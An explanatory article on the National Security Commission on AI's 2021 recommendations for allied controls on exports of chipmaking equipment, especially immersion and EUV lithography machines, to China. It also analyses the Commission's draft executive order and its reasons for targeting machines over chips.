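# The National Security Commission on AI's proposals to control chipmaking equipment exports

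## What is chipmaking equipment, and how were its exports controlled before 2021?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission) was a temporary body that the US Congress created in 2018 to advise the government on AI and national defence. According to the Commission's *Final Report*, Section 1051 of the defence authorization act for 2019 directed it to recommend ways of advancing AI and related technologies for national security, and to consider competitiveness, research, the workforce and military risks. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, as the White House (2018) noted when President Trump signed the act. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told Congress that they had drafted bills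 and executive orders. The Commission could not itself make rules or refuse anyone a licence. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records that the commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021. The report recommended, among many other things, that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together refuse China the machines that make advanced chips.

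### The machines and their makers

Chipmaking equipment is the machinery used in a chip factory, or fab. Official texts call it semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated that it accounts for up to 80% of the cost of building a fab, and found that firms from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the world market.

A fab builds chips layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon. A chip may have dozens of layers. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes the cycle for a single layer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of material. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a transparent plate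 that carries the circuit pattern, and the resist dissolves where the light has struck it. An etching machine carves the exposed pattern into the film below. In some layers, an ion implanter shoots atoms into the exposed areas instead. Other machines strip off the remaining resist, clean the wafer and polish it flat for the next film. Inspection machines check for errors throughout, since a flaw in an early layer can ruin everything built on top of it.

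Different countries lead at different steps. In 2024 Dutch firms (essentially just ASML) had 79% of the lithography market and Japanese firms (Nikon and Canon) had 17%, according to CSET's analysis of revenue data from the research firm TechInsights. American firms, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research, had 61% of the deposition market, against 15% for Japanese firms and 11% for Dutch firms. American firms also had 59% of the market for dry etching, the kind of etching that matters most for advanced chips, and Japanese firms had 29%. Another American company, KLA, leads in inspection. Japan's strongest position is in machines that coat and develop photoresist, where Japanese firms held 96% of the market, CSET told the US Commerce Department.

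In 2019, the last full year of data available at the time of the Commission, Chinese toolmakers had about 2% of the market for deposition tools and about 2% of the market for dry etching tools. By 2024, they had 7% of the deposition market and 11% of the dry etching market.

### Nodes, wavelengths and repeated exposures

The industry names each generation of chip technology, or node, in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), but no part of a "7 nm" chip has to measure 7 nm. Each new node fits roughly twice as many transistors in the same area as the node before, according to Khan (2021) in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. At the start of 2021, the best factories were producing 5 nm chips. China's leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was making small quantities of 14 nm chips, three generations and about six years behind.

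Lithography does most to determine which nodes a factory can reach. Khan and colleagues sort the machines by their light source, with sales and main sellers as of 2019:

| Light source | Wavelength | Most advanced node served | Main sellers | Sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i-line | 365 nm | 350 nm | Canon, ASML, Nikon | $0.69 billion |
| Krypton fluoride (KrF) | 248 nm | 150 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon | $0.96 billion |
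| Argon fluoride (ArF), dry | 193 nm | 65 nm | ASML, Nikon | $0.78 billion |
| Argon fluoride, immersion | 193 nm | 7 nm | ASML, Nikon | $5.8 billion |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 5 nm | ASML | $3.1 billion |

The Chinese firm Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment offered machines of the first three types, but chipmakers used them mostly for packaging finished chips. No Chinese company sold the last two types. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that immersion machines are now in low-volume production in China, with about five planned for 2026.

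The odd thing in the table is the third and fourth rows. Dry and immersion machines use the same 193 nm light, yet one type stops at the 65 nm node and the other goes on to 7 nm. Part of the explanation is optical, and it starts from the formula that ASML gives for the smallest feature a machine can print:

feature size = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens system can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the shape of the illumination and the quality of the resist, and has a physical minimum of 0.25. Toolmakers can therefore achieve finer features by shortening the wavelength, increasing the numerical aperture or lowering k1 towards 0.25.

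Immersion enlarges the aperture. The numerical aperture equals the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer, multiplied by the sine of the steepest angle at which light arrives. Air has an index of about 1, so a dry lens cannot get past 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, and a film of it under the lens lifts the ceiling. ASML went from 0.93 to 1.2 in a single step, which it announced in *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005). Later machines reached 1.35, close to the most that water allows. EUV machines have a much smaller aperture, 0.33 in the standard model, but their wavelength is about fourteen times shorter. With realistic values of k1:

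- Immersion: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- EUV: 0.30 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

The manufacturer, ASML, gives similar figures. Its product page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, an immersion machine, lists a resolution of 40 nm, or 38 nm for the simplest patterns, and its *EUV lithography systems* page lists 13 nm. Even at the lowest physically possible k1, an immersion machine's resolution would be about 36 nm.

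A machine with a 40 nm limit can make a 7 nm chip by multiple patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparse ones that the machine can print. The limit means that the machine can print lines 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps between them, a pattern that repeats every 80 nm. Despite its name, a 7 nm chip has wiring that repeats at roughly 40 nm at its finest, so the factory has to halve the repeat distance. In the simplest version, it prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by half a period, and prints and etches the lines in between. Another version needs only one exposure. The factory prints a line, deposits a thin film on both of its side walls and removes the line itself, which leaves two narrower lines. Doing this once reduces the repeat distance from 80 nm to 40 nm, and doing it twice reduces it to 20 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's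 Future Looks Even Brighter* credits double and quadruple patterning with extending the older machines far beyond their original range.

Extra passes take time and reduce yield, the share of chips that work. Each one requires more coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, which occupy machines that could be processing other wafers. Each pass must also align almost exactly with the last. ASML specifies an alignment error of at most 1.6 nm for wafers that stay on one immersion machine, and 2.5 nm for wafers that move between two. If every extra pass spoiled 1% of the remaining chips, only about 74% would be left after thirty extra passes. ASML promotes its newest EUV machines, whose aperture of 0.55 allows features of 8 nm, as a way to reduce the number of process steps, and with them defects, cost and production time.

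A country denied EUV machines by export controls can still make chips well below 16 nm if it has enough immersion machines and accepts the waste. Khan judged in January 2021 that without EUV, Chinese factories would not get past the 7 nm node. Multiple patterning also replaces one difficult exposure with many rounds of deposition and etching, so the country would depend more on deposition and etching machines, in which American and Japanese firms lead.

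EUV machines are very hard to copy. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, explains that lasers produce the light by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each 30 micrometres across. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with near-flawless mirrors instead of lenses. ASML itself reportedly makes only about 15% of the machine. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and the lasers come from Trumpf, also in Germany, and Cymer, an American company that ASML owns.

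### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission for a company to send particular goods to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export licensing for most civilian technology. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) describes the licensing system as it stood shortly before the Commission reported.

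Some licence requirements depend on the item (list-based controls). BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of technologies defined by their technical properties, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item to any buyer in China. In 2020 the list covered EUV scanners, some deposition machines and some ion implanters, but no etching or inspection machines. Other requirements depend on what the buyer will do with the item (end-use controls) or who the buyer is (end-user controls), and these can apply to unlisted goods. Examples include US rules on military end use and the Entity List, a register of organizations to which exporters need a licence to ship specified goods, often any goods under US jurisdiction.

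The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits, and they had mostly approved those for listed chip technology going to China. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, which Khan attributed largely to a shrinking list of controlled machines. Under presumptive denial, officials refuse by default, and the exporter has to show a reason for approval. Khan thought equipment controls would achieve little as long as officials reviewed applications case by case.

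The memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua shows what the stricter policy could do. BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2018, with presumptive denial, after the American chipmaker Micron accused it of stealing trade secrets. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its machines. Engineers from Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and those from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. By 2019 the company had halted operations. Khan suggests that ASML, a Dutch company, left for a commercial reason, since a lithography machine is of little use to a fab that cannot get the deposition, etching and inspection machines that go with it.

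US export rules can also apply to goods abroad. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product needs an American licence if controlled American components exceed a set share of its value, typically 25% for goods bound for China. The direct product rule can extend US export law to an item made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology or machines. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had been getting around its Entity List entry by having its chips made at foreign fabs such as those of Taiwan's TSMC. In 2020 the US used the direct product rule to bar Huawei from obtaining chips from any factory in the world that used American chipmaking equipment.

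The main forum for governments to coordinate export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that maintains a common list of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all belong and base their national lists on it. But the arrangement is not binding. Each member writes the entries into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, so two members with identical lists can reach opposite decisions on the same sale. Changes to the list need consensus among all members, including Russia. Khan expected agreement there on tighter chip controls to be slow and difficult.

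### What was already off limits in early 2021

EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to send one to China. SMIC had ordered one. The US government pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch decided not to renew ASML's licence, so the machine never shipped. This was the most consequential restriction on chipmaking equipment then in force, but it depended on a single licensing decision that a later Dutch cabinet could have reversed without changing any law.

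The United States also brought SMIC under its military end-use rules during 2020 and added the company to the Entity List in December. The terms were narrower than those for Fujian Jinhua. Officials would presume denial only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nm and below. They would review applications for all other items case by case, including those for SMIC's existing 14 nm production.

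The Wassenaar list did not cover immersion machines. Its entry for lithography covers a scanner if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or if it can print features of 45 nm or less. Immersion machines use ArF light, which is exactly 193 nm, so they do not meet the first criterion. For the second, the entry prescribes the resolution formula above with k1 fixed at 0.35, although factories had long since achieved lower values. For the best immersion machine, the formula gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nm, which is over the threshold, even though the machine prints 38 nm lines in practice. A Chinese chipmaker with no military ties and no place on the Entity List could therefore buy immersion scanners from ASML or Nikon, and etching and inspection machines from American suppliers, without an export licence for any of them.

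## What exactly did the Commission recommend?

The Commission's report has 16 chapters of general recommendations. Its annexes, which the Commission called Blueprints for Action, list concrete steps for particular departments. The equipment proposal belongs to Chapter 14, on technology protection, and its exact terms take up about two of the 24 pages in that chapter's Blueprint. Most of the other pages deal with foreign investment, research security and visas.

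### Presumptive denial for advanced lithography

The Commission asked the State and Commerce Departments to align American, Dutch and Japanese export policy on "high-end" chipmaking equipment. All three governments would adopt a policy of presumptive denial for sales of such equipment to China. The Commission specifically named EUV machines, as well as immersion machines that can make chips at the 16 nm node and below. It had proposed an earlier version in July 2020.

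For ASML, the new part of the proposal was the restriction on immersion machines. Van Gerven wrote in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, an article for the Dutch trade press, that the company's EUV licence had lapsed in 2019 and the Dutch government had set no date for finishing its review. Observers generally assumed that the licence was on hold indefinitely. The Commission's plan would have made refusal the stated policy of three governments and extended it to immersion machines, which had almost twice the worldwide sales of EUV machines in 2019.

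The plan also covered all of China, whereas US restrictions on SMIC applied to a single company. The Commission proposed to refuse sales "to China", with no exception for civilian chipmakers or foreign-owned factories there.

The wording varies a little in strength. The Blueprint says all three states "should establish" presumptive denial. *Technology Protection*, a chapter summary the Commission published online, calls for officials to work "toward" such a policy, which leaves room for a partial agreement.

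The Commission did not specify which immersion machines its plan covered. The Blueprint says in an endnote, citing Khan, that immersion machines in general can mass-produce chips at the 28 nm node and below, and that the more sophisticated models can go under 16 nm. But the Commission gave no resolution, aperture or alignment figure to distinguish those models from the rest. Officials would need one because the node is a property of the finished chip, and a factory can use the same scanner to print a 28 nm chip with few exposures and a 7 nm chip with many. If the three governments blocked exports of all immersion machines, they would also block equipment for making much older kinds of chip.

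Presumptive denial is a rule for deciding licence applications, so it has no effect on exports that don't need a licence. The Wassenaar list did not cover immersion machines, and the Commission seems to have overlooked this. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) mentions the list's 45 nm entry in a footnote, but warns only that the Wassenaar Arrangement is not binding. It does not mention the formula that puts immersion machines outside that entry. The Netherlands and Japan would have had to add these machines to their own control lists before they could presume denial, and the Blueprint does not spell out that step.

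For EUV, the Commission wanted to control specialized components as well as complete scanners, and it listed resist processing tools, light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. A ban on finished scanners alone could have let a Chinese toolmaker buy the parts that are hardest to make for its own machine from ASML's suppliers. Resist processing tools are a slightly odd inclusion because they are separate machines, not parts of a scanner. The mirrors and many of the laser parts come from German companies, but the Commission did not name Germany as a party to the agreement.

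The Commission expected that China would struggle to build its own leading-edge chip factories and that its somewhat older production lines would decline as equipment became harder to repair. NSCAI's January draft specified that the policy would slow Chinese efforts to make 7 nm or 5 nm chips at scale, and would constrain production at 16 nm and below by making existing machines harder to repair or replace.

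The part of that argument about replacement follows directly from the proposal, since a factory that could not buy immersion scanners could not replace worn-out ones. The part about repair is weaker, because the only components the Commission listed were for EUV machines, and SMIC had never received its EUV machine. The machines that needed repair were immersion scanners and the etching, deposition and inspection tools used with them. The Commission did not propose to restrict spare parts for these machines, or visits by the toolmakers' engineers, whose departure had helped to shut down Fujian Jinhua.

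### What was to wait

A second set of instructions to the State and Commerce Departments concerned everything beyond lithography. The departments were to assess how far existing US controls on chipmaking equipment had affected China's advanced chip industry. Depending on the result, and on whether the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their rules on EUV and immersion machines, the United States "could subsequently consider" controls on further chokepoints. (A chokepoint here is a product that very few countries can supply and that a buyer cannot do without.)

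The Commission gave one example, atomic layer etching tools, which remove material from a wafer roughly one layer of atoms at a time. The United States would restrict them together with Japan and the United Kingdom, and only if existing controls had failed to slow China's progress. The Commission set no deadline for assessing those controls and no measure of their success or failure.

The order of the two steps suggests that "high-end" equipment meant lithography machines and the parts and other machines used with them. The wording of the first proposal could also cover every advanced etching, deposition and inspection machine, but that would have left little to consider in the second step.

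The first step would have cost American toolmakers little directly, because none of them sold immersion or EUV machines and the Commission left their main products, deposition, etching and inspection tools, for later. It was asking two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, to give up sales first. Their officials could reasonably have objected, but the Commission also proposed a tax credit in return that would create new customers for their toolmakers.

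The Commission did not say what Washington should do if either ally refused. The Blueprint does not mention the direct product rule, a possible means of pressure that the United States had used against Huawei less than a year earlier.

### The draft executive order

The Blueprint ends with a ten-section draft executive order for the President to sign. Its first section sets out four principles. First, export controls cannot replace investment and innovation, and their purpose is to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks". Second, the government should plan controls together with measures to promote American industry. Third, controls should be targeted, strategic and coordinated with allies. Fourth, the government should be sparing with export controls but more willing to screen foreign investment, because screening does less harm to American companies.

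Under the third principle the Commission wrote a test for any new control on technologies such as AI that have both civilian and military uses. The test has three parts:

- The control must be clearly defined and aimed at a chokepoint, where it will affect a competitor's national security capabilities strongly and American industry less.
- It must have a clear strategic objective, and must take into account how much time and money the competitor would need to develop a substitute.
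- The government must coordinate it with the main allies that can make the same product. Otherwise American firms lose the market and the competitor buys from someone else.

The Commission's lithography proposal does well on the first and third parts. Only two companies sold the machines, both in allied countries, and the plan depended on agreement with those countries. It falls short on the second part. The objective is clear enough, but the Blueprint doesn't estimate how long China would need, or how much it would have to spend, to build its own immersion machines. That estimate matters a great deal for a policy of delay, because the allies would gain a long lead in exchange for lost sales if China needed fifteen years, but would lose the sales and then face a new competitor if it needed only five.

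Several later sections of the order carry deadlines:

| Deadline | Task | Responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 days after signature | Complete lists of "emerging" and "foundational" technologies that need controls | A task force under the Secretary of Commerce |
| 180 days after signature | Host a meeting with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment | Secretary of State |
| 180 days after signature | Report on using AI to help review licence applications | Secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury |
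| 60 days after the meeting | Report to the President on the allies' exports, laws and intentions | Secretary of State |

Section 7 of the order, on chipmaking equipment, calls for the meeting and the report that follows it. The Secretary of State, in consultation with the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, would invite senior officials from the two countries and, "if deemed appropriate", from other allies that make such equipment, which could have included Germany or the United Kingdom. The meeting was meant to move all the participants' licensing policies towards presumptive denial for China.

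The report to the President would cover whether the allies were selling such equipment to China, what rule changes each would need to match the United States, and how willing each was to make them. It would also cover any other ways to cooperate on equipment controls. If President Biden had signed the order on the day the Commission's report came out, the meeting would have been due by 28 August 2021 and the follow-up report by 27 October at the latest.

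Section 7 of the order is modest for the centrepiece of the policy. It requires a meeting and a report, but does not restrict any machines or set a date by which the allies must agree. Although an American president could hardly have ordered more from foreign governments, the order also does not direct the Commerce Department to adopt presumptive denial for American exports.

The task force could have helped fill the gap over immersion machines by identifying them as a technology needing control, since Section 7 covers equipment that is either listed by the Wassenaar Arrangement or "identified by the Task Force". The task force's lists were due 60 days before the deadline for the meeting, so American diplomats would have had a definition to bring. The Dutch and Japanese lists mattered far more than an American one, which would have had little direct effect on sales because no American company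 made the machines.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies that were essential to national security but not yet controlled. By March 2021 it had not identified any. The Commission acknowledged that the department was short of staff and money and had reason to be careful, but called the length of the delay "unacceptable". In the main text of the Blueprint, the Commission therefore asked the department to propose rules, with initial lists of these technologies, by 31 December 2021.

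### Legal powers and technical staff

An agreement among three governments would work only if each could carry it out. According to the *Blueprint for Action*, many allies had no legal power to impose export controls on their own and left such decisions to the Wassenaar Arrangement or the European Union. The Commission wanted the State and Commerce Departments to press these allies to pass laws creating this power and to have enough officials to use it, starting with countries that had strong technology industries and weak controls. The Blueprint does not name these countries, so it is unclear whether the Commission thought the Netherlands or Japan needed new laws.

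Russia could block any change at Wassenaar, so the Commission also wanted allies to negotiate elsewhere. Once they had national powers to control exports, a few producing countries could agree on a control and each enact it at home.

The Commission found that the Commerce, State and Treasury Departments lacked the technical experts to design good controls and the analysts to enforce them. It proposed that the Commerce Department set up a network of experts at research centres that already worked for the government, including some at universities, to advise on new rules and individual licence applications as they came up. The department would also have to consult its outside technical committees before issuing any rule on emerging technology. It already had a committee for this purpose, with about 20 specialists from companies, universities and think tanks, but the committee did not meet between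 June 2018 and May 2020.

The Commission also suggested having AI systems sort licence applications by risk before officials read them. It thought such systems might eventually decide some applications without human involvement. It asked for a study first, covering the systems' accuracy, the data available to train them, and the cost.

These proposals affect lithography more than their general wording suggests. The Commission left agencies to decide where to draw the line between ordinary and advanced immersion machines, even though it judged that those agencies lacked the expertise to do so.

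### Two generations ahead

The Commission tied the controls to the aim of keeping the United States two generations ahead of China in designing and making leading-edge chips. Schmidt and colleagues told Congress the lead should be "at least two" generations. They also aimed to have more than one source of these chips on American soil.

It is unclear how to measure the lead. If it means SMIC's distance from the world's best factories, the goal was already met in early 2021. But Schmidt and colleagues told Congress that the United States relied almost entirely on foreign sources for its most advanced chips. The manufacturing lead belonged largely to Taiwan and South Korea, and the United States benefited from it as a customer. In its January draft, NSCAI credited the United States with its own lead of roughly two generations in chip design. It added that this lead could lose value over time,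 because each new generation of conventional chips brought a smaller improvement than the last.

The equipment proposal also did not fully match the goal of a two-generation lead, because its 16 nm threshold was fixed while the goal shifts as the best factories advance. When the best factories make 5 nm chips, a country two generations behind makes 10 nm chips, and when they reach 3 nm, it makes 7 nm chips. If Khan was right that Chinese factories could not get past 7 nm without EUV machines, withholding EUV alone would have been enough to preserve the lead once production reached 3 nm, for as long as China had no substitute. It would not have been enough at the 5 nm stage, because a Chinese factory making 7 nm chips with immersion machines would have been only one generation behind. The case for restricting immersion machines therefore rested partly on protecting the lead until production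 reached 3 nm, and partly on a wish to hold China back further than the stated goal required.

The Commission's plan for staying ahead combined export controls with a tax credit for companies that built chip factories in the United States. In the January draft, the Commission supported a credit of 40% of the cost of buildings and equipment through 2024, falling to 30% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. The credit would be refundable, so a company would receive the full amount even if it owed less than that in tax. According to the draft, existing American incentives lowered the cost of a factory by 10 to 15%, compared with 25 to 30% in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Congress had considered the credit but had not passed it.

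The Commission hoped that the credit would also make the Dutch and Japanese governments more willing to adopt strict controls. New American factories would need scanners from ASML and Nikon and other machines from Japan, and those orders could make up for lost sales to China. Companies from allied countries could also claim the credit, so it would attract chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung as well as American ones.

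The Blueprint gives no figures to support this. China accounted for 29% of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018, the largest share of any country, but the Commission did not estimate how much of that trade the controls would end or how many machines the new factories would buy. The credit could also compensate toolmakers only to the extent that it led chipmakers to build factories they would not have built anywhere else. If TSMC built a factory in Arizona instead of Taiwan, it would buy much the same machines, and ASML would gain nothing.

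The Commission also recommended federal funding for American companies to develop equipment for making chips at 3 nm and beyond. That would strengthen the American position, but it might create competitors for the Dutch and Japanese firms whose governments Washington was trying to persuade.

### A lighter rule for AI chips

The Commission proposed much milder measures for the chips themselves. It warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips could do the American chip industry more harm than good. Its concern with AI chips was human rights, especially the use of American hardware for mass surveillance. Its draft cited press reports that American chips powered a supercomputer in Xinjiang that the authorities used to monitor Uyghurs.

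The Commission recommended an end-use control on very powerful or specialized AI chips designed or made by American companies. Exporters could not supply these chips for mass surveillance. A company selling them to China would have to certify that they would not be used for designated human rights abuses. It would also report its sales to BIS every three months, listing quantities and buyers. The Commission did not suggest a figure for the performance threshold. The Commerce Department would set it and raise it as chips improved.

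The January draft makes clear that a seller that signed the certificate and filed its reports could ship without a licence. The Commission presented this as an advantage, since licences cause delay and uncertainty. This rule would not have stopped a Chinese company from buying large numbers of the best American chips to train a commercial AI system, or a military supplier from buying them by hiding its purpose. The Commission conceded that end-use controls would not stop a determined adversary from acquiring technology. It expected them to discourage American companies from knowingly assisting in abuses, and to give the government a record of where the most powerful chips went. That record would have been incomplete, because the Commission did not propose to track resales.

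The draft executive order covers most of the Commission's other proposals on export controls but has no section on AI chips. A president who signed it as written would have started the talks on lithography machines but left chip sales unchanged.

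## Why did the Commission target machines rather than chips or software?

The mild rule for AI chips fits the Commission's wider reasoning. The Commission expected that if China could not make advanced chips, it would have to keep buying them from the United States and its allies, who would then have some say over how China used them. The Commission set out this argument in a July 2020 memo, much of which resembles papers that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan were writing at CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

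### The interim report and the Georgetown papers

The Commission had taken up the question before those papers appeared, in an interim report released on 4 November 2019. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Congressional Commission Highlights Priorities for Advancing AI* (2019) welcomed the Commission's support for research funding and workforce development. The Commission divided AI into hardware, algorithms and data, and argued that officials should judge separately whether export controls could work on each. The law firm MassPoint read the interim report as a hint that chip hardware was the likely chokepoint.

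Flynn's February 2020 paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared the options in more detail. According to CSET's summary, Flynn thought controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and non-military data would probably fail, and would damage the government's relations with AI companies. Existing rules covered the most sensitive specialized software and military data. Flynn therefore recommended controlling chipmaking equipment, and leaving AI chips alone until those controls were in place.

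If Washington cut off chipmaking machines first, China could not easily replace any chips that Washington later withheld. Were chips cut off while China could still buy the machines, Chinese companies would have a strong motive to build their own factories and the means to equip them.

Khan and Flynn turned this into a full proposal in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (April 2020). They wanted the allies to stop granting export licences for lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nm and below, and to refuse them by default for other equipment that only the allies could supply. Chinese companies then had 15.2% of the world's chip factory capacity, or 3% if advanced production is given more weight. Khan and Flynn estimated that the controls could reduce those shares to 10.6% and 0.2%. This estimate is for complete success rather than the likely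 outcome, because it assumes that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below as its imported machines wore out.

### How the Commission ranked hardware, data and algorithms

NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, a July 2020 memo, ranked the parts of AI by how well export controls would work on them, with hardware first, data second and algorithms last. Within hardware, the Commission preferred controls on chipmaking equipment to controls on chips.

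The Commission considered algorithms extremely hard to control. Many were already public, and they changed constantly, which made them hard to define in a regulation. It feared that heavy controls on all AI software would drive American companies to move their research abroad. Software for battlefield use was a better target, but the Commerce Control List already covered it.

Data looked slightly more promising as a target for controls. The Commission asked officials to consider future controls on important datasets, bulk genetic or personal information about Americans, and model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. It did not propose a rule for any of these.

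The Commission argued that controls on general-purpose chips would probably fail unless every country able to make them took part. It left open tighter controls on specialized AI chips later. That would have been a substantial change, since American list-based controls did not then cover graphics processors, the chips most widely used for AI, as Khan noted in 2020.

The claim that too many countries make chips is true of older chips but not of the most advanced ones. Khan and Flynn counted 26 companies that could make chips at 45 nm and below or planned to, 12 at 16 nm and below, and only three at 5 nm (TSMC, Samsung and Intel). Leading-edge chipmaking was therefore almost as concentrated as lithography, and the producers were in the United States or places friendly to it. Flynn's point about the order of controls is a better reason for starting with machines, because it holds even if the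 allies could have blocked chip sales effectively.

### The four reasons for choosing equipment

The Commission gave four reasons for making equipment its main target. The first was AI's growing need for computing power. OpenAI had estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year. This growth shows that AI developers need many chips, but not that they need the newest ones. A developer can partly compensate for older chips by buying more of them and paying for more electricity. The argument is stronger the more this adds to the developer's costs, which the Commission did not estimate.

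The Commission also pointed to China's reliance on imports. Semiconductors were China's largest import in 2016, at more than $200 billion, and the country had no significant capacity to make chips below 14 nm. It was investing heavily to change this and hoped to lead the industry by 2030.

Another reason was that the machines were hard to copy or steal. An EUV machine cost $120 million and weighed 180 tons, and shipping one took 20 trucks or three full Boeing 747s, which made smuggling very difficult. Khan knew of no case in China of anyone diverting chipmaking equipment from the factory that ordered it, and noted that the machines are easy to damage and that toolmakers usually help install them.

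But a machine's weight does not stop anyone from copying its design. The Commission's example was an EUV machine, a type China had never received, but Chinese factories already had immersion machines that their engineers could study. The Commission also overstated what an EUV ban alone would achieve by calling EUV machines necessary for chips at 7 nm and below. Immersion machines can also make 7 nm chips, as the Commission acknowledged on the next page.

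The Commission's last reason was that the United States and two allies, Japan and the Netherlands, held over 90% of the market and were home to the eight largest toolmakers. Lithography was even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML had 88% of the market for immersion machines, and Japan's Nikon had the rest. Washington would need to persuade only two governments, but it would need both, because if only the Dutch stopped selling immersion machines, Nikon could take over ASML's Chinese customers as fast as it could expand production.

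NSCAI's January 2021 draft combined the last two of the four reasons, leaving three. It also cited a historical precedent, saying that American export controls had held back the Chinese government's efforts to build a modern military jet engine for nearly 30 years. This lends some support to the Commission's case, but jet engines are very hard to build even without export controls, so the controls may explain only part of the delay.

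### Dependence as leverage

The Commission conceded in July 2020 that restricting machines would not by itself prevent China from getting advanced chips. But it saw a benefit in making China rely more on American and allied chipmakers, because this would give the United States "significant leverage over China's future capabilities".

Khan and Flynn explained how such leverage could work. If the allies withheld machines, China's advanced factories would stop growing and Chinese companies would import more of their best chips. The countries that made those chips would sell them freely for civilian use but not to China's military or surveillance apparatus, which would have no good Chinese substitute. In his January 2021 paper, Khan suggested refusing chips for military AI, codebreaking, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. He also suggested extending the restrictions to large purchases of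 cloud computing, since a buyer can rent computing power without importing a chip.

This plan requires chip sales to continue. Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to keep exporting chips for peaceful commercial purposes, partly because those exports took orders away from Chinese factories. If Washington also stopped civilian sales, Chinese companies would have to buy domestic chips even if they were slow and expensive, and their money would help pay for the factories that the equipment controls were supposed to hold back. Washington would also lose the ability to threaten to cut off those sales.

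The argument is weak on how to refuse sales to military buyers while still selling to civilian ones. That requires end-use and end-user controls, which NSCAI itself did not expect to keep high-end components out of the wrong hands for long. A complete embargo would be harder to evade, but it would end the trade that gave the United States its leverage. The United States could still have threatened an embargo in a crisis, but that leverage was better suited to deterring a few serious actions than to policing thousands of individual sales.

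Washington had only partial control over the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan and South Korea made most of them, and neither was a party to the Commission's proposed agreement on lithography. Khan and Flynn expected the United States to coordinate chip controls with both. Khan also described how Washington could act without their consent by controlling foreign-made chips, as it had already done with Huawei.

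### How 45 nm became 16 nm

In July 2020 the Commission wanted to restrict China's production of chips at 45 nm and below, which it assessed as the most useful for advanced AI. In its January 2021 draft, it lowered the threshold to 16 nm, with almost the same wording about usefulness for AI, and it kept 16 nm in the final report. The Commission did not explain this shift of three chip generations in about six months in either the draft or the final *Blueprint for Action*.

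The original 45 nm figure has two possible sources. Chipmakers mainly use immersion machines at the 45 nm node and below, so 45 nm is a natural boundary for controlling them. It is also the figure in the Wassenaar list, which the Commission cited in a footnote. Khan and Flynn wrote that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan already controlled lithography machines capable of 45 nm but usually granted licences. However, the Wassenaar figure is a machine's calculated resolution, not a node, so Khan and Flynn, and the Commission after them, seem to have treated the two as the same.

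The likeliest explanation for the move to 16 nm is in Khan's paper of January 2021, which compares four possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Chinese equipment market affected (2021 projection) | Cost of using chips just outside the threshold, relative to 5 nm chips | Khan's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 nm | $9.6 billion | 25 times | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm | $7.5 billion | 13 times | Highly effective in at least the near term |
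| 16 nm | $1.1 billion | 5 times | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | None | Less than 2 times | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

Khan called 45 nm the boldest option but thought that 28 nm or 16 nm would work better over time. SMIC already had many immersion machines for its 40 nm production, so a 45 nm threshold would have done little to reduce China's supply of such chips. China had very little capacity at 16 nm and was not yet trying to build the full range of equipment it would need. A 45 nm threshold would also have put almost nine times as much business at risk as a 16 nm one. But it would have left China with much worse chips, which cost about 25 times as much to use as the best ones, compared with five times under a 16 nm threshold.

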